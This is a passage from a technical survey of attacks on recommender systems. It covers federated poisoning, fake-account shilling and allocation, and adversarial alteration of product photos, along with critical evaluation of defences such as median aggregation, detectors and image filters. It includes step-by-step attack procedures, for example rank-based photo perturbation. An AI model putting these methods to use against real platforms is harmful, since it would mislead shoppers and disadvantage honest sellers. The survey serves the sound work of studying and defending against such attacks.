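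| Defence | Dot product: exposure, IPE | Dot product: exposure, UEA | Dot product: accuracy | Neural network: exposure, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.4% | 57.7% | 100% |
| Limit on update size (NormBound) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Median | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.8% | 48.5% | 55.9% | 100% |
| Most typical update (Krum) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 100% |
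| Average of typical updates (MultiKrum) | 79.0% | 59.2% | 55.7% | 100% |
| MultiKrum, then trimmed mean (Bulyan) | 49.4% | 79.0% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Regularisation (the paper's own) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 0% |

Three of the six defences stopped both PIECK attacks almost completely on the dot-product model, so the abstract's claim that existing defences are ineffective is true only of the neural network. The researchers argue that the median must fail, but they assume that half of all users are malicious, which is the most the median can tolerate in ordinary federated learning. With 5 percent malicious users, honest updates should narrowly outnumber false ones on this dataset, and the median did work. The Amazon dataset would be a much harder test because the attacker would have almost all the updates.

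The target receives the same number of honest and false updates in both models, so these counts can't explain why the same defences failed on the neural network. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a learned scoring function is easier to poison. Yan and colleagues also found that the median weakened their attack on a neural network when very few users were malicious, but became ineffective once about 1 percent were. If that holds for MovieLens-100K, the attacker succeeded with at most about 13 percent of the updates for any film. One possible reason is that honest updates for an item point in different directions, so a small group that always pushes the same way can shift the median a little in every round. Their attack also altered the shared network, to which every user contributes.

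A simpler countermeasure would have honest devices train on more of the items their users passed over. With ten such items for each chosen one, accuracy on MovieLens-100K without an attack was practically unchanged at 57.3 percent. The share of false updates for an unchosen film would fall from 44 to about 7 percent. PIECK-UEA still reached 90 percent of users when the server only added up the updates, but Zhang and colleagues didn't combine the larger samples with the median, which needs an honest majority. Each device would also have to do more computing and upload more data.

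### Changing how honest users train

The researchers' own defence works on users' devices. Each honest device identifies popular items the way the attacker does, then trains with the loss

usual loss − β × R₁ − γ × R₂.

R₁ is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of popular and less popular items in the user's training data. Because the loss falls as R₁ rises, training pulls the two groups together, so an attacker can't easily tell what distinguishes a popular item's vector. R₂ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the popular items' vectors and the user's own, which measures how much their distributions differ. Raising it makes popular items' vectors poor approximations of users' vectors. The weights β and γ set the strength of each term.

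With both terms of the defence, the target's exposure fell from 100 percent to zero on the neural network and to at most 1.3 percent on the dot-product model. In a list of 20, PIECK-IPE still put the target in front of 7 percent of users, so the defence had left it ranked between 11th and 20th for some of them.

The defence lowered accuracy under PIECK by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points on the dot-product model and by 1.0 to 1.7 on the neural network. Without the defence, the dot-product model's accuracy varied by about 0.7 points between attacks. On MovieLens-1M, the defence also added 0.47 seconds to each training round for the dot-product model and 1.13 seconds for the neural network. A term that pulls niche items towards best sellers might well affect whether those items still reach the people who would like them, and overall accuracy gives little indication of this.

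Used separately, the defence's two terms don't affect the attacks as intended. The researchers designed R₂ to stop PIECK-UEA, but R₂ alone left that attack with 69 percent exposure. R₁, designed to stop PIECK-IPE, reduced PIECK-UEA's exposure to zero by itself, with a larger loss of accuracy, but left PIECK-IPE's at 26 percent. The defence may therefore work for reasons other than those given in the paper, which makes its effect on a different attack harder to predict.

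Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against an older attack, A-HUM, which starts from random user vectors, and the defence stopped it. They didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker might let a few fake users train normally on invented histories, then use the resulting user vectors in place of popular items. Yan and colleagues tested the defence against their own newer attack, which was not built to evade it. On MovieLens-100K, the target item still appeared in the top ten recommendations for five of the seven targeted users.

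The researchers also did not deliberately pick a popular target. By the formula, if half the users on MovieLens-100K had chosen a film, the attacker would send only about 9 percent of the updates for that film, so the median should protect it better than a rare one. The regularisation defence might protect a popular film less, since R₁ acts on a device's less popular items and would not affect a popular target.

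## Choosing which users should see the item

A target output can also specify which users should see the item, since most sellers don't need to reach everyone. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) give the example of a children's fantasy author who would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. The choice of audience also affects the attack's chance of success, because a change that raises an item in some users' recommendations can lower it in others'.

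The segment attack promotes an item to people who like similar items. The attacked model is an item-based recommender, which predicts a user's rating for a film from the same user's ratings of similar films. Each fake account gives the top rating to the target film and a few films the audience likes, and one star to everything else. These top ratings are almost four stars above the account's average, so the recommender treats the target and the chosen films as similar.

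On MovieLens-100K, the audience was users who had given four or five stars to at least three of five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The attacker needed only a public list of well-known horror films. The researchers chose this audience deliberately but sampled the 50 films to promote so that their ratings matched those of the whole catalogue. When fake accounts made up 1 percent of profiles, the promoted film reached a much larger share of the horror fans than of all users. The attack also strongly affected users who liked only two of the five films.

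### Which objectives learned fake users achieved

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, used an algorithm to design fake user profiles and tested several objectives on a matrix factorization model. A neural network first generates 64 profiles that resemble real ones. The attacker then slightly changes the ratings in these profiles, retrains the recommender, checks whether the objective has improved, and repeats. The attacker must know how the recommender trains and be able to see its predicted scores for real users.

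| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower one film's predicted rating for one user | Fell in 68 of 70 trials |
| Remove a user's top film from first place | Succeeded for 134 of 135 users |
| Remove a user's top film from the top ten | Succeeded for 53 of 55 users |
| Lower a film's average predicted rating by at least one point among all users who had not rated it | Succeeded for 6 of 29 films; no fall at all for another 6 |

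The geometry of dot products helps to explain why the average is so hard to change. Suppose the fake ratings move a film's vector by (−0.5, 0). The film's score falls by 0.5 for a user at (1, 0.4) but rises by 0.5 for a user at (−1, 0.4), so their average stays the same. If the user vectors do not move,

change in average score = average user vector · change in item vector.

When users' tastes vary widely, their vectors point in many directions and average to a short vector, so even a large change to the item hardly affects its average score.

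An attacker who wants to hurt a film only needs to lower its score for people who would otherwise have it recommended to them. Christakopoulou and Banerjee therefore targeted the user with the highest predicted rating for the film among those who had not rated it. For *The Joy Luck Club*, this lowered the predicted rating by an average of 8 points for the five users with the highest predicted ratings and by more than 2 points for the top 80, but raised it by almost 6 points for the bottom five. Users with similar tastes have vectors that point in roughly the same direction, so lowering the film's score for one tends to lower it for the others.

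These changes are suspiciously large. Ratings only go up to five, but predictions for the top user's other films moved by 60 to 70 points at the extremes. The model may have been unstable because the researchers used very weak regularisation, the penalty that stops vectors from growing too long. Similar users should still move together in a better-tuned model, but probably by much less.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee also used fake accounts to help chosen groups. They reduced the gap between the model's prediction errors for women and men from 0.04 to almost zero. They also raised the recommendation hit ratio for several age groups on the ratings they had optimised for, but not on other ratings by users in the same groups.

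The paper includes no test of a defence. As evidence that the fake accounts would go unnoticed, it reports that the fake and real ratings of each film had nearly the same distribution, with an average distance close to zero. But the average user on MovieLens-1M has rated only about 4.5 percent of the films, so even blank profiles would have an average total variation distance of just 0.045 from real ones.

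### Estimating what each fake account gains

Some users need more fake accounts than others before the target appears in their recommendations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, propose a method called UBA that estimates this for each user and divides a fixed number of accounts accordingly. An account devoted to a user imitates that user's history and also likes the target. For user u, item i and t devoted accounts, let

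Y(u, i, t) = probability that i appears in u's top K.

The attack difficulty is the whole curve of Y(u, i, t) as the number of accounts, t, increases. The gain from adding one more account, Y(u, i, t) − Y(u, i, t − 1), is called uplift, a marketing term for the extra sales an offer brings in.

If the attacker has a surrogate model, UBA estimates the curve by simulation. It gives every target user the same number of fake accounts, trains the surrogate, and records which target users have the item in their top K. It does this about ten times for each number of accounts, typically from one to six. If the item appears in a user's list in four of ten runs, the estimate for that user and number of accounts is 0.4. On MovieLens-1M, sixty runs of about an hour each would take two to three days on one graphics card.

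With only ten runs, an apparent uplift of 0.1 could easily be chance. The simulation also tests six accounts per user by giving six to all 50 users at once, which takes 300 accounts, although the actual budget is 100. Some of the effect measured for one user may therefore come from accounts assigned to others. Wang and colleagues leave this interference for future work.

Without a surrogate, UBA counts paths from the user to an item they liked, then to another person who liked it, and finally to the target. If one real person liked the target and shares three liked items with the user, there are three paths. A fake account that likes the target and copies 20 of the user's liked items adds 20 more. The estimate is

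Y ≈ α × (number of paths)^β,

where α and β are constants, both set to 1 by default. This takes about a minute.

Path counts and predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.998, but Wang and colleagues calculated it from the averages of 50 large groups of user–item pairs. The correlation for individual pairs could be much weaker. Their proof assumes data so sparse that the cube of the average number of likes per user or item is far below the number of items. On MovieLens-1M, that cube is more than 200 times the number of items. The default formula also gives the same uplift for each additional account that copies the same number of likes, so it misses the diminishing returns and thresholds that the simulation can find.

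### Dividing a fixed number of accounts

Suppose an attacker has four fake accounts and three target users. These probabilities are illustrative.

| User | No accounts | 1 account | 2 accounts | 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Carl | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An attacker who always picks the largest next uplift gives three accounts to Ana and one to Carl. The probabilities then add up to 0.95, which is the expected number of users who get the recommendation. This attacker never discovers that a third account for Ben would add 0.70, because the first two add so little. The best division gives one account to Ana and three to Ben, for a total of 1.40.

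UBA finds the best division by dynamic programming, a standard way to solve the knapsack problem of filling a limited space with the most valuable items. It works out the best total for every possible budget with Ana alone, then adds Ben:

best total for Ana and Ben with j accounts = largest value over k of (best total for Ana with j − k accounts + Ben's probability with k accounts).

With four accounts to allocate, giving Ben zero, one, two or three yields a total of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 or 1.40, respectively. The method stores the best result for each budget, then repeats the calculation with Carl included. Giving Carl an account would lower the total to 1.15, so he gets none.

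### How many of the 50 target users saw the item

Wang and colleagues tested UBA on films from MovieLens-1M, games from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They drew one target item at random from the most popular fifth of each catalogue and one from the least popular fifth. To find users who might plausibly be interested, they took those with one to nine interactions in the target's category. They then sampled 50 of these users who were hard to attack, but did not explain how they measured difficulty.

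The attacker had 100 fake accounts and, by default, the histories of 20 percent of users, but did not know the victim model. Wang and colleagues combined UBA with three existing methods for generating fake profiles, including AIA, the attack by Tang and colleagues described earlier. They also tested a simpler variant that divides the accounts randomly among the 50 users. The table shows HR@10 for those users on MovieLens-1M.

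| Profile generator | Aimed at everyone | Aimed at the 50, random division | UBA, no surrogate | UBA, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| AUSH | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Leg-UP | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Targeting the right users accounts for most of the improvement. With AIA, it raised the number of users reached from one to ten, and UBA's allocation added two or three more. An earlier method, DADA, reached three. Li, Di and Chen designed DADA because they found that existing attacks wasted effort on users with little interest in the target item (*Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, 2022).

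The small differences between methods are uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they averaged five runs for each target, but every figure for the 50 users is a multiple of 0.02, which is one user's share of the 50. Averages of five runs would usually fall between those multiples.

The attack also reached users who had no fake account assigned to them. With 500 target users and still only 100 fake accounts, AUSH with UBA and a surrogate had a hit ratio of 0.39, or about 195 users, at least 95 of whom must have had no assigned account. This spillover makes the attack more effective but undermines UBA's assumption that each user's probability of seeing the item depends only on the fake accounts assigned to that user.

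The same attack reached many users outside the target group. For the popular film, it raised HR@10 among all 5,950 users from 0.005 to 0.019, or from about 30 users to 113. If the results for the 50 target users are for the same film, at most 16 of the 83 additional users were in the target group.

### One photo for one user or for everyone

Sellers can also choose an audience without adding fake ratings if the recommender uses product photos. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, make small changes to a product's photo so that it ranks higher for a chosen user. The recommender passes the photo through a public image network, which turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and computes scores from that vector with a private model. The attacker has a copy of the public network and can work out how each pixel affects the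 vector. How the vector affects the score has to be estimated from ranks:

1. Make 32 slightly different versions of the photo and compute each one's vector.
2. Upload each version and note the product's rank for a mock user, an account the attacker controls.
3. Convert each rank r in a catalogue of N products into an approximate score, 1 − r/N.
4. Find how strongly each number in the vector would have to affect the score to explain all the changes. Many solutions fit, so take the one with the smallest squared values.
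5. Combine these estimates with the public network's gradients and change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.

If the original photo ranks 400th in a catalogue of 1,000 products and two versions of it rank 390th and 420th, the attacker treats these as score changes of +0.01 and −0.02. The real changes may differ in size, but this doesn't matter because the attacker uses only the direction of each pixel's effect. Twenty rounds of 32 versions each take 640 uploads. Using 2,048 versions per round gives a single exact solution, but it made the attack fail. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the solution fits one set of versions too closely.

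The mock users represent the audience:

| Audience | What the attacker knows | Mock users | Who counts in the hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | The user's full history | One copy of the user | That user |
| Segment | One product that everyone in the segment has chosen | One account with only that product | Everyone who chose it |
| General population | Nothing about individual users | 200 accounts with one random product each | 1,000 random users |

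The researchers sampled the users, segments and promoted products at random. For single users of a clothing recommender, 53 percent of attacks put the product in the top 20, compared with 91 percent for a white-box attacker. The share fell to 23 percent when the attacker could see only the top 1 percent of the ranking (about 4,550 products). On electronics, the attack reached the top 20 for 27 percent of users, even though adding photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2 percent.

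To target the general population, the researchers first tried to raise the product's score for each of the 200 mock users in turn. This failed because each change lowered the score for many of the others. All users see the same photo, so a change that suits one taste can make the product less appealing to someone with the opposite taste. The researchers then ranked the mock users by their score for the product before each step and tried to raise the score for the user a quarter of the way down the list. This method focuses on users whose scores are already relatively high and ignores those who are unlikely ever to see the product.

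With only the top 1 percent of the ranking visible, this attack reached about 1.6 percent of users, far below the 23 percent hit ratio for attacks on single users under the same restriction. But 1.6 percent of the 127,055 people in the clothing data is about 2,000 people, while a successful attack on a single user is only certain to reach that user. A seller therefore cannot choose an audience from the hit ratios alone.

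### The audience a seller wants and the one an attacker can see

A seller wants to reach people who might buy the product but would not otherwise have seen it. UBA maximises the number of people who see the item, whether or not they would buy it. In the small example, it gives Carl no fake accounts even if he is the only likely buyer. To correct this, an attacker could multiply each person's probability of seeing the item by the expected profit from showing it to them, but would first have to estimate that profit.

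People with shared tastes are easier to target together because the same change tends to work on all of them. Mao and colleagues found that IndirectAD was more effective on a group with similar preferences than on a random one. Some attackers may also want to keep an item away from everyone else. Yan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who targets older people through their interest in medications. Their federated attack pulls the target group towards the item and pushes other users away. Yan and colleagues consider perfect separation infeasible because people in different groups often choose the same items and the attacker does not know who belongs to which group.

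An attacker usually can't see real users' recommendations, so they can't easily tell whether an attack has worked. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker sees only the lists that the recommender returns to the fake accounts, while the researchers measure success on real users. Cohen and colleagues' attacker similarly can only hope that the mock users resemble the intended audience. The segment attack requires the least knowledge of individual users, since a list of popular horror films, for example, is enough to define its audience.

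### Detecting accounts that imitate the audience

Of these experiments, only those on UBA include defences. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors that remove suspected fake users before training. PCA looks for groups of fake users, and FAP passes suspicion scores between connected users and items. FAP is the Catch the Black Sheep detector that did worse than guessing against IndirectAD. The table shows HR@10 for the 50 target users, with ranges covering both versions of UBA.

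| Profile generator | UBA, no defence | UBA, PCA | UBA, FAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | 0.24–0.26 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.10–0.12 |
| AUSH | 0.28–0.30 | 0.18–0.22 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Leg-UP | 0.18–0.26 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.06–0.08 |

FAP reduced the number of people reached to two to six out of 50. It may have worked better here than against IndirectAD because the attacker used 100 accounts instead of ten, many of which imitated the same few people. Wang and colleagues don't report how many real users the detectors removed.

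Neither detector is suited to the photo attack, which needs no fake ratings for the promoted product and only one mock user to reach a segment. Cohen and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods for detecting altered images and training more robust models, but they test neither approach. A platform could also limit how often sellers replace a photo, since hundreds of uploads for one product would be unusual. The attacker can use fewer uploads, but this lowers image quality somewhat. Reaching about half of the individually targeted users on the clothing data took 240 uploads over 15 rounds of changes to the photo, compared with 512 uploads over eight rounds when the attacker tested more versions per round.

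## Making a product image resemble a chosen class or a real item

A seller who uploads product photos can alter one until an image classifier assigns the product to a more popular class, or until the photo's features are close to those of a best seller. These intermediate targets are easier to compute than a place in users' recommendations, and the attacker hopes that reaching one will improve the product's rank. The attack by Cohen and colleagues needs no intermediate target because it works from the product's observed ranks.

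Most of the experiments use VBPR, which adds photos to matrix factorization. An image network turns each photo into a vector of features, and for a given user VBPR ranks items by

score = b + (user vector · item vector) + (taste vector · image features),

where b is the item's general appeal and the taste vector describes what this user likes in photos. VBPR has no data from which to learn b or the item vector for a product nobody has bought, so the photo matters most for new products.

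### From socks to running shoes

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, altered photos of a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that a classifier took them for a more frequently recommended one, such as running shoes. If F is the classifier, x the original photo and t the chosen class, the attacker looks for a photo x* with

F(x*) = t and distance(x, x*) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest permitted change. The recommender does not appear in this objective.

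They used two standard methods to find x*. FGSM changes every pixel once, by the full ε, in whichever direction makes class t more likely. PGD takes several smaller steps, as the white-box Order Attack does.

The recommender affects the choice of classes. The code that Di Noia and colleagues published generates recommendations from the unaltered photos and analyses them to help select the source and target classes, so the target class is chosen deliberately rather than sampled. To do the same, an attacker would need many users' recommendation lists as well as the image network, though a page of best sellers might be enough to show which classes are popular.

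Di Noia and colleagues report that the attack changed the recommendation lists on two fashion datasets, while people still recognised the products in the altered photos. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, evaluates such attacks with a category hit ratio, which measures the altered category's share of the top K. A platform can use this ratio to see how far its lists have shifted, but it is less useful to a seller, who can alter only her own photos. If the ratio rises for socks, the increase could come entirely from other sellers' products.

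### Borrowing from a best seller

*Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) targets a particular product instead of a class. The attacker picks a popular item, called the hook, and tries to give a new product's photo similar features. An attacker can find a hook by watching what sells well or what the platform advertises. Liu and Larson used the most frequently chosen item in each dataset, which was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans for Amazon men's clothing and a grey coat for Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site.

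The attacks promoted 1,000 target products per dataset, sampled at random from those that no user had interacted with. The study focused on new products partly because a platform could stop sellers from replacing a photo once a product has customers, but must let them upload one at the start.

The three attacks require different amounts of knowledge, and the semantic attack requires only a hook. To promote a pair of shoes using the jeans as the hook, the attacker pastes a picture of the jeans next to the shoes, as if suggesting an outfit, or photographs a model wearing both. The shoes remain clearly visible, so buyers are not misled about what they will get. Liu and Larson tested only the pasted version, c-SEMA, because staging 1,000 photographs would have taken too long.

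For the expert attack, EXPA, the attacker also needs the recommender's image network, which is often publicly available. The attacker searches for small pixel changes δ that minimise

‖features(photo + δ) − features(hook)‖.

The insider attack, INSA, requires every user's vector, which normally only someone inside the company could get. The attacker changes the pixels to directly raise the product's predicted scores across all users, without using a hook. Liu and Larson consider this scenario unrealistic but use it to estimate the worst possible damage. In the main tests of EXPA and INSA, pixel values could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, twice the largest change in the Order Attack experiments.

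### Why a successful imitation can lower the score

Suppose an image network describes each photo with two numbers, and a classifier labels a product a running shoe if the second number is larger. The table shows how much the photo contributes to the score for a user with the taste vector (2, 1).

| Photo | Features | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sock | (0.6, 0.4) | sock | 1.6 |
| Sock altered to change its class | (0.45, 0.55) | running shoe | 1.45 |
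| Sock altered to resemble the hook | (0.3, 0.8) | running shoe | 1.4 |
| Hook, a popular running shoe | (0.5, 1.5) | running shoe | 2.5 |

Changing the sock's class lowered its score. The altered photo lies just past the boundary between the two classes, far from the shoe this user likes. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) likewise argues that attacks on classifiers cannot directly change an item's rank.

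Moving towards the hook can fail too. The third photo is closer to the hook than the original, at a distance of 0.7 instead of 1.1, but it scores even lower because it has a lower value for the feature this user cares about most. The hook is still a better target in principle than the running shoe class, because matching its features exactly would make the photo part of the score equal the hook's for every user. Getting the classifier to confidently label the photo a running shoe doesn't guarantee this.

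Even if a product's image features exactly match the hook item's, the product doesn't get the hook's general appeal or purchase history. If people buy the jeans for their price, shoes whose photo has the same features won't gain that advantage.

For some recommenders, a popular product is the wrong target. AlexRank, the simplest recommender that Liu and Larson attacked, ranks products by the average squared distance between their features and those of everything the user has chosen, smallest first. Suppose someone has bought a shirt with features (2, 0) and jeans with features (0, 2). An exact copy of the jeans photo has an average of (8 + 0)/2 = 4. A photo with features (1, 1), which matches neither purchase, has an average of 2 and ranks higher.

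### Results for products nobody had bought

Liu and Larson used an ordinary recommender to select 1,000 candidates for each user. They added the new product and one item the user had chosen, then had an image-based recommender rank all 1,002. The new product therefore skipped the retrieval stage, as it might on a platform that deliberately shows people some new products.

They also tested TAaMR under these conditions, targeting the class with the most interactions, which was T-shirts on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. The table shows the change in HR@5. DVBPR is a recommender that trains its own image network and ranks items by their photos alone.

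| Attack | Amazon: AlexRank | Amazon: VBPR | Amazon: DVBPR | Tradesy: AlexRank | Tradesy: VBPR | Tradesy: DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR@5 before any attack | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| TAaMR with FGSM | −0.0010 | +0.0014 | +0.0070 | −0.0002 | +0.0183 | −0.0008 |
| TAaMR with PGD | +0.0100 | −0.0011 | −0.0005 | +0.0019 | −0.0014 | −0.0004 |
| c-SEMA | +0.0006 | +0.0010 | +0.0171 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 | −0.0006 |
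| EXPA | +0.0025 | +0.0133 | +0.0636 | −0.0001 | +0.0026 | +0.0373 |
| INSA | +0.8285 | +0.2661 | +0.7201 | +0.9396 | +0.0761 | +0.2700 |

Targeting a hook item worked more reliably than targeting a class. EXPA, which uses a hook, raised the hit ratio in five of six cases, while TAaMR, which uses a class, raised it in only five of twelve. Liu and Larson conclude that their attacks are a greater threat than TAaMR, but the table fully supports this only for INSA. On AlexRank and VBPR, the better version of TAaMR beat EXPA in three of four cases, although an attacker could hardly have known in advance which version to use.

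EXPA's large gains all come from DVBPR, where the comparison probably favours it. Liu and Larson computed the TAaMR photos on AlexNet, a public network unlike the one in DVBPR, and attribute TAaMR's weak results there to this. EXPA's objective uses the recommender's own image network, which an outsider would not normally have in the case of DVBPR.

The choice of target class and hook also affected the results. T-shirts had the most interactions of any class on Amazon, but their 9,468 interactions were less than 4 percent of the total. A class can also have the most interactions because it contains many products, even if none of them is popular. On Tradesy, the grey coat itself seldom ranked in the top five, so Liu and Larson did not expect products that imitated it to rise much.

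If the new product were ranked randomly among the 1,002, it would be in the top five for 0.5 percent of users. EXPA exceeded this rate in three of the six cases and c-SEMA in one. In that one case, c-SEMA put the product in the top five for about 580 additional users on Amazon, and it requires no technical knowledge from the attacker.

With the same limit on pixel changes, INSA put the average new product in the top five for 72 percent of Amazon users on DVBPR, compared with 6 percent for EXPA. The permitted changes were therefore large enough, and EXPA fell short because the attacker tried to make the image resemble a pair of jeans instead of trying to raise the users' scores.

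### Aiming at users' tastes

Later attacks were designed to make better use of popular products. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that groups photos by similarity and imitates the most popular product in the target's group, and another, SPAF, that transfers the visual style of popular items to the target. The paper's own attack, also called AUV-Fusion, is designed to match the photo to the tastes of real users rather than to a particular product.

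The attacker has the histories of a tenth of the users and the photos of the products in them, but does not know the recommender or its image network. The attack works as follows:

1. Learn a vector for each of these users from the products they chose and from the photos of those products.
2. Use a small neural network to turn the user vectors into a change to a compressed version of the target's photo.
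3. Rebuild the photo with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise from a picture step by step.
4. Train the small network to lower a weighted sum of three losses. Two of them penalise visible changes to the photo's content and structure, and the third is lower when the photo's features, computed with a public image network, point the same way as the user vectors.

Ling and colleagues target the ten products with the fewest interactions. Liu and Larson found at least 1,000 products with no interactions in each of the same two datasets, so this rule doesn't determine which ten to target. Ling and colleagues don't explain how they broke the tie.

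The table shows HR@10 on the Amazon data. AMR is a version of VBPR with adversarial training.

| Recommender | EXPA | INSA | SPAF | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.0006 | 0.0026 | 0.0053 | 0.0300 |
| DVBPR | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0028 |
| AMR | 0.0024 | 0.0049 | 0.0064 | 0.0118 |

Against VBPR, AUV-Fusion put the average target in the top ten for about 1,030 of 34,244 users, nearly six times as many as SPAF did. On Tradesy, both attacks had an HR@20 of 0.0137 against VBPR. When 100 people had five seconds to pick the original from each pair of photos, they found AUV-Fusion's altered photos harder to spot than those of the other attacks.

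Ling and colleagues give no hit ratio for the unaltered photos, so the table doesn't show how much any attack gained. One of their tests suggests that AUV-Fusion's gain is smaller than it looks. When they switched off the change based on users' tastes, so that the generator only rebuilt each photo, HR@10 on VBPR was still 0.0136, more than twice SPAF's figure. Either these ten products already ranked fairly well, or rebuilding a photo raises the product's rank regardless of users' tastes.

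In another test, the attacker learned from Tradesy users and then attacked VBPR on Amazon. HR@10 was 0.0282, slightly below the 0.0300 achieved with Amazon's own users. When the attacker learned from Amazon users and attacked Tradesy, HR@10 was 0.0070, marginally above the 0.0069 achieved with Tradesy's own users. Ling and colleagues present the Amazon result as evidence that the attack transfers between platforms. It also suggests that the attack depends little on the particular tastes of the users it targets.

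INSA's low figures do not contradict Liu and Larson's results, because INSA needs the users' vectors and Ling and colleagues tested every attack without inside knowledge.

### Adversarial training and image compression

AMR, which was designed mainly to make recommendations more accurate, applies adversarial training to the model's internal values instead of to the photos. Liu and Larson found that it offers little protection from a seller who alters photos. On Amazon, INSA reached an HR@5 of 0.748 on AMR and 0.268 on ordinary VBPR, while EXPA reached 0.0185 on AMR and 0.0150 on VBPR. Ling and colleagues tested four attacks on both models. On the Amazon data, AMR had a lower HR@10 than VBPR under AUV-Fusion but a higher one under the other three. On Tradesy, AMR had a lower HR@20 than VBPR under all four.

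A platform could instead train the image network on altered photos. This method protects image classifiers, but *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) found that it failed to protect recommenders.

Liu and Larson also tried to remove the pixel changes by compressing the photos or storing them with fewer colour levels, and checked how much of this was needed to return the hit ratio to that of an unaltered photo. Even the strongest settings almost never achieved this against INSA. Both methods sometimes worked against EXPA, but a platform would have to apply them to every photo, and the strongest settings leave hardly any of the product recognisable. Longer user and item vectors seem to help somewhat, since both VBPR and DVBPR were more vulnerable with short ones.

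### Cleaning photos and detecting altered ones

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts a filter in front of the recommender and leaves the recommender unchanged. In the filter, a neural network trained on pairs of clean and altered photos rebuilds the clean version. Its training loss compares both the pixels and the features that an image network extracts, because tiny pixel changes can cause large changes in the features. The filter can also resize each rebuilt photo slightly at random and pad the edges, which disturbs any remaining manipulation.

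A second network, the detector, compares each uploaded photo with its rebuilt version. Rebuilding should hardly change an unaltered photo, so the system flags the upload as altered if the distance between the two versions exceeds 0.2. Yin and colleagues trained the filter and detector together. Without the detector, the filter restored considerably less of the recommender's accuracy.

The main tests use an untargeted attacker who knows the model and only wants to ruin the recommendations. The table shows HR@10 on the Amazon menswear data for products that users had chosen, ranked against 100 random ones.

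| Photos | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with filter | VBPR with filter and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.426 | 0.427 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Altered with FGSM | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| Altered with PGD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.272 |

The filter barely reduced accuracy on clean photos and almost fully reversed the one-step attack. Against PGD, it restored less than two thirds of the original hit ratio, even with random resizing. Yin and colleagues report similar results for DVBPR, but on both datasets each of these figures is about 1.112 times the corresponding VBPR figure, to within rounding. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the DVBPR results add little independent support.

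The detector classified 88 to 97 percent of photos correctly in a test where about half were altered. On a real platform, altered photos would be much rarer. If 100 out of 100,000 photos were altered and the detector was right 95 percent of the time for both altered and unaltered photos, it would catch 95 altered photos and wrongly flag about 5,000 unaltered ones.

Yin and colleagues also tested the filter on targeted attacks against VBPR. For pixel changes of up to 16 steps, they measured the prediction shift, which is the average change in the promoted products' scores across all users.

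| Attack | Shift without filter | Shift with filter |
|---|---|---|
| INSA | 4.25 | 0.12 |
| EXPA | 5.30 | 0.12 |
| TAaMR with FGSM | 6.38 | 0.33 |
| TAaMR with PGD | 7.37 | 0.98 |

The filter removed 87 to 98 percent of the shift, but this doesn't establish how many users would still see the product. In Liu and Larson's results, the average score and exposure sometimes moved in opposite directions. When they used INSA on VBPR with the Tradesy data, the average score fell by 0.79 while HR@5 rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783. With c-SEMA on DVBPR, the average score rose by 1.19 while HR@5 fell from 0.0011 to 0.0005. The average includes many users who are unlikely to see the product either way.

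Yin and colleagues trained the filter on photos altered with FGSM and PGD, and they name this small range of attack methods as a limitation. They did not test the filter against an attacker who knows about it. Liu and Larson had warned that such an attacker could adapt INSA or EXPA to get past upload screening by adding the screening to the attack's loss. AUV-Fusion's changes might also be harder to remove, since a generator rebuilds the whole photo instead of adding noise to it. Ling and colleagues did not test AUV-Fusion against this kind of filter, and AMR was the only defended recommender they attacked. The semantic attack adds no noise that a filter could remove, and a filter that erased the jeans from the photo would also damage legitimate pictures of outfits.

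## Item codes and written answers as targets in language-model recommenders

Some recent recommenders use a language model to generate recommendations one token (a word, part of a word or a special symbol) at a time. Some of these models output an item's catalogue code, while others answer in ordinary sentences, and an attacker's target output can be either. A target code is easy to check for because each code belongs to one item. A written target is harder to define because a model can recommend the same item in many ways.

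### How a model writes an item's code

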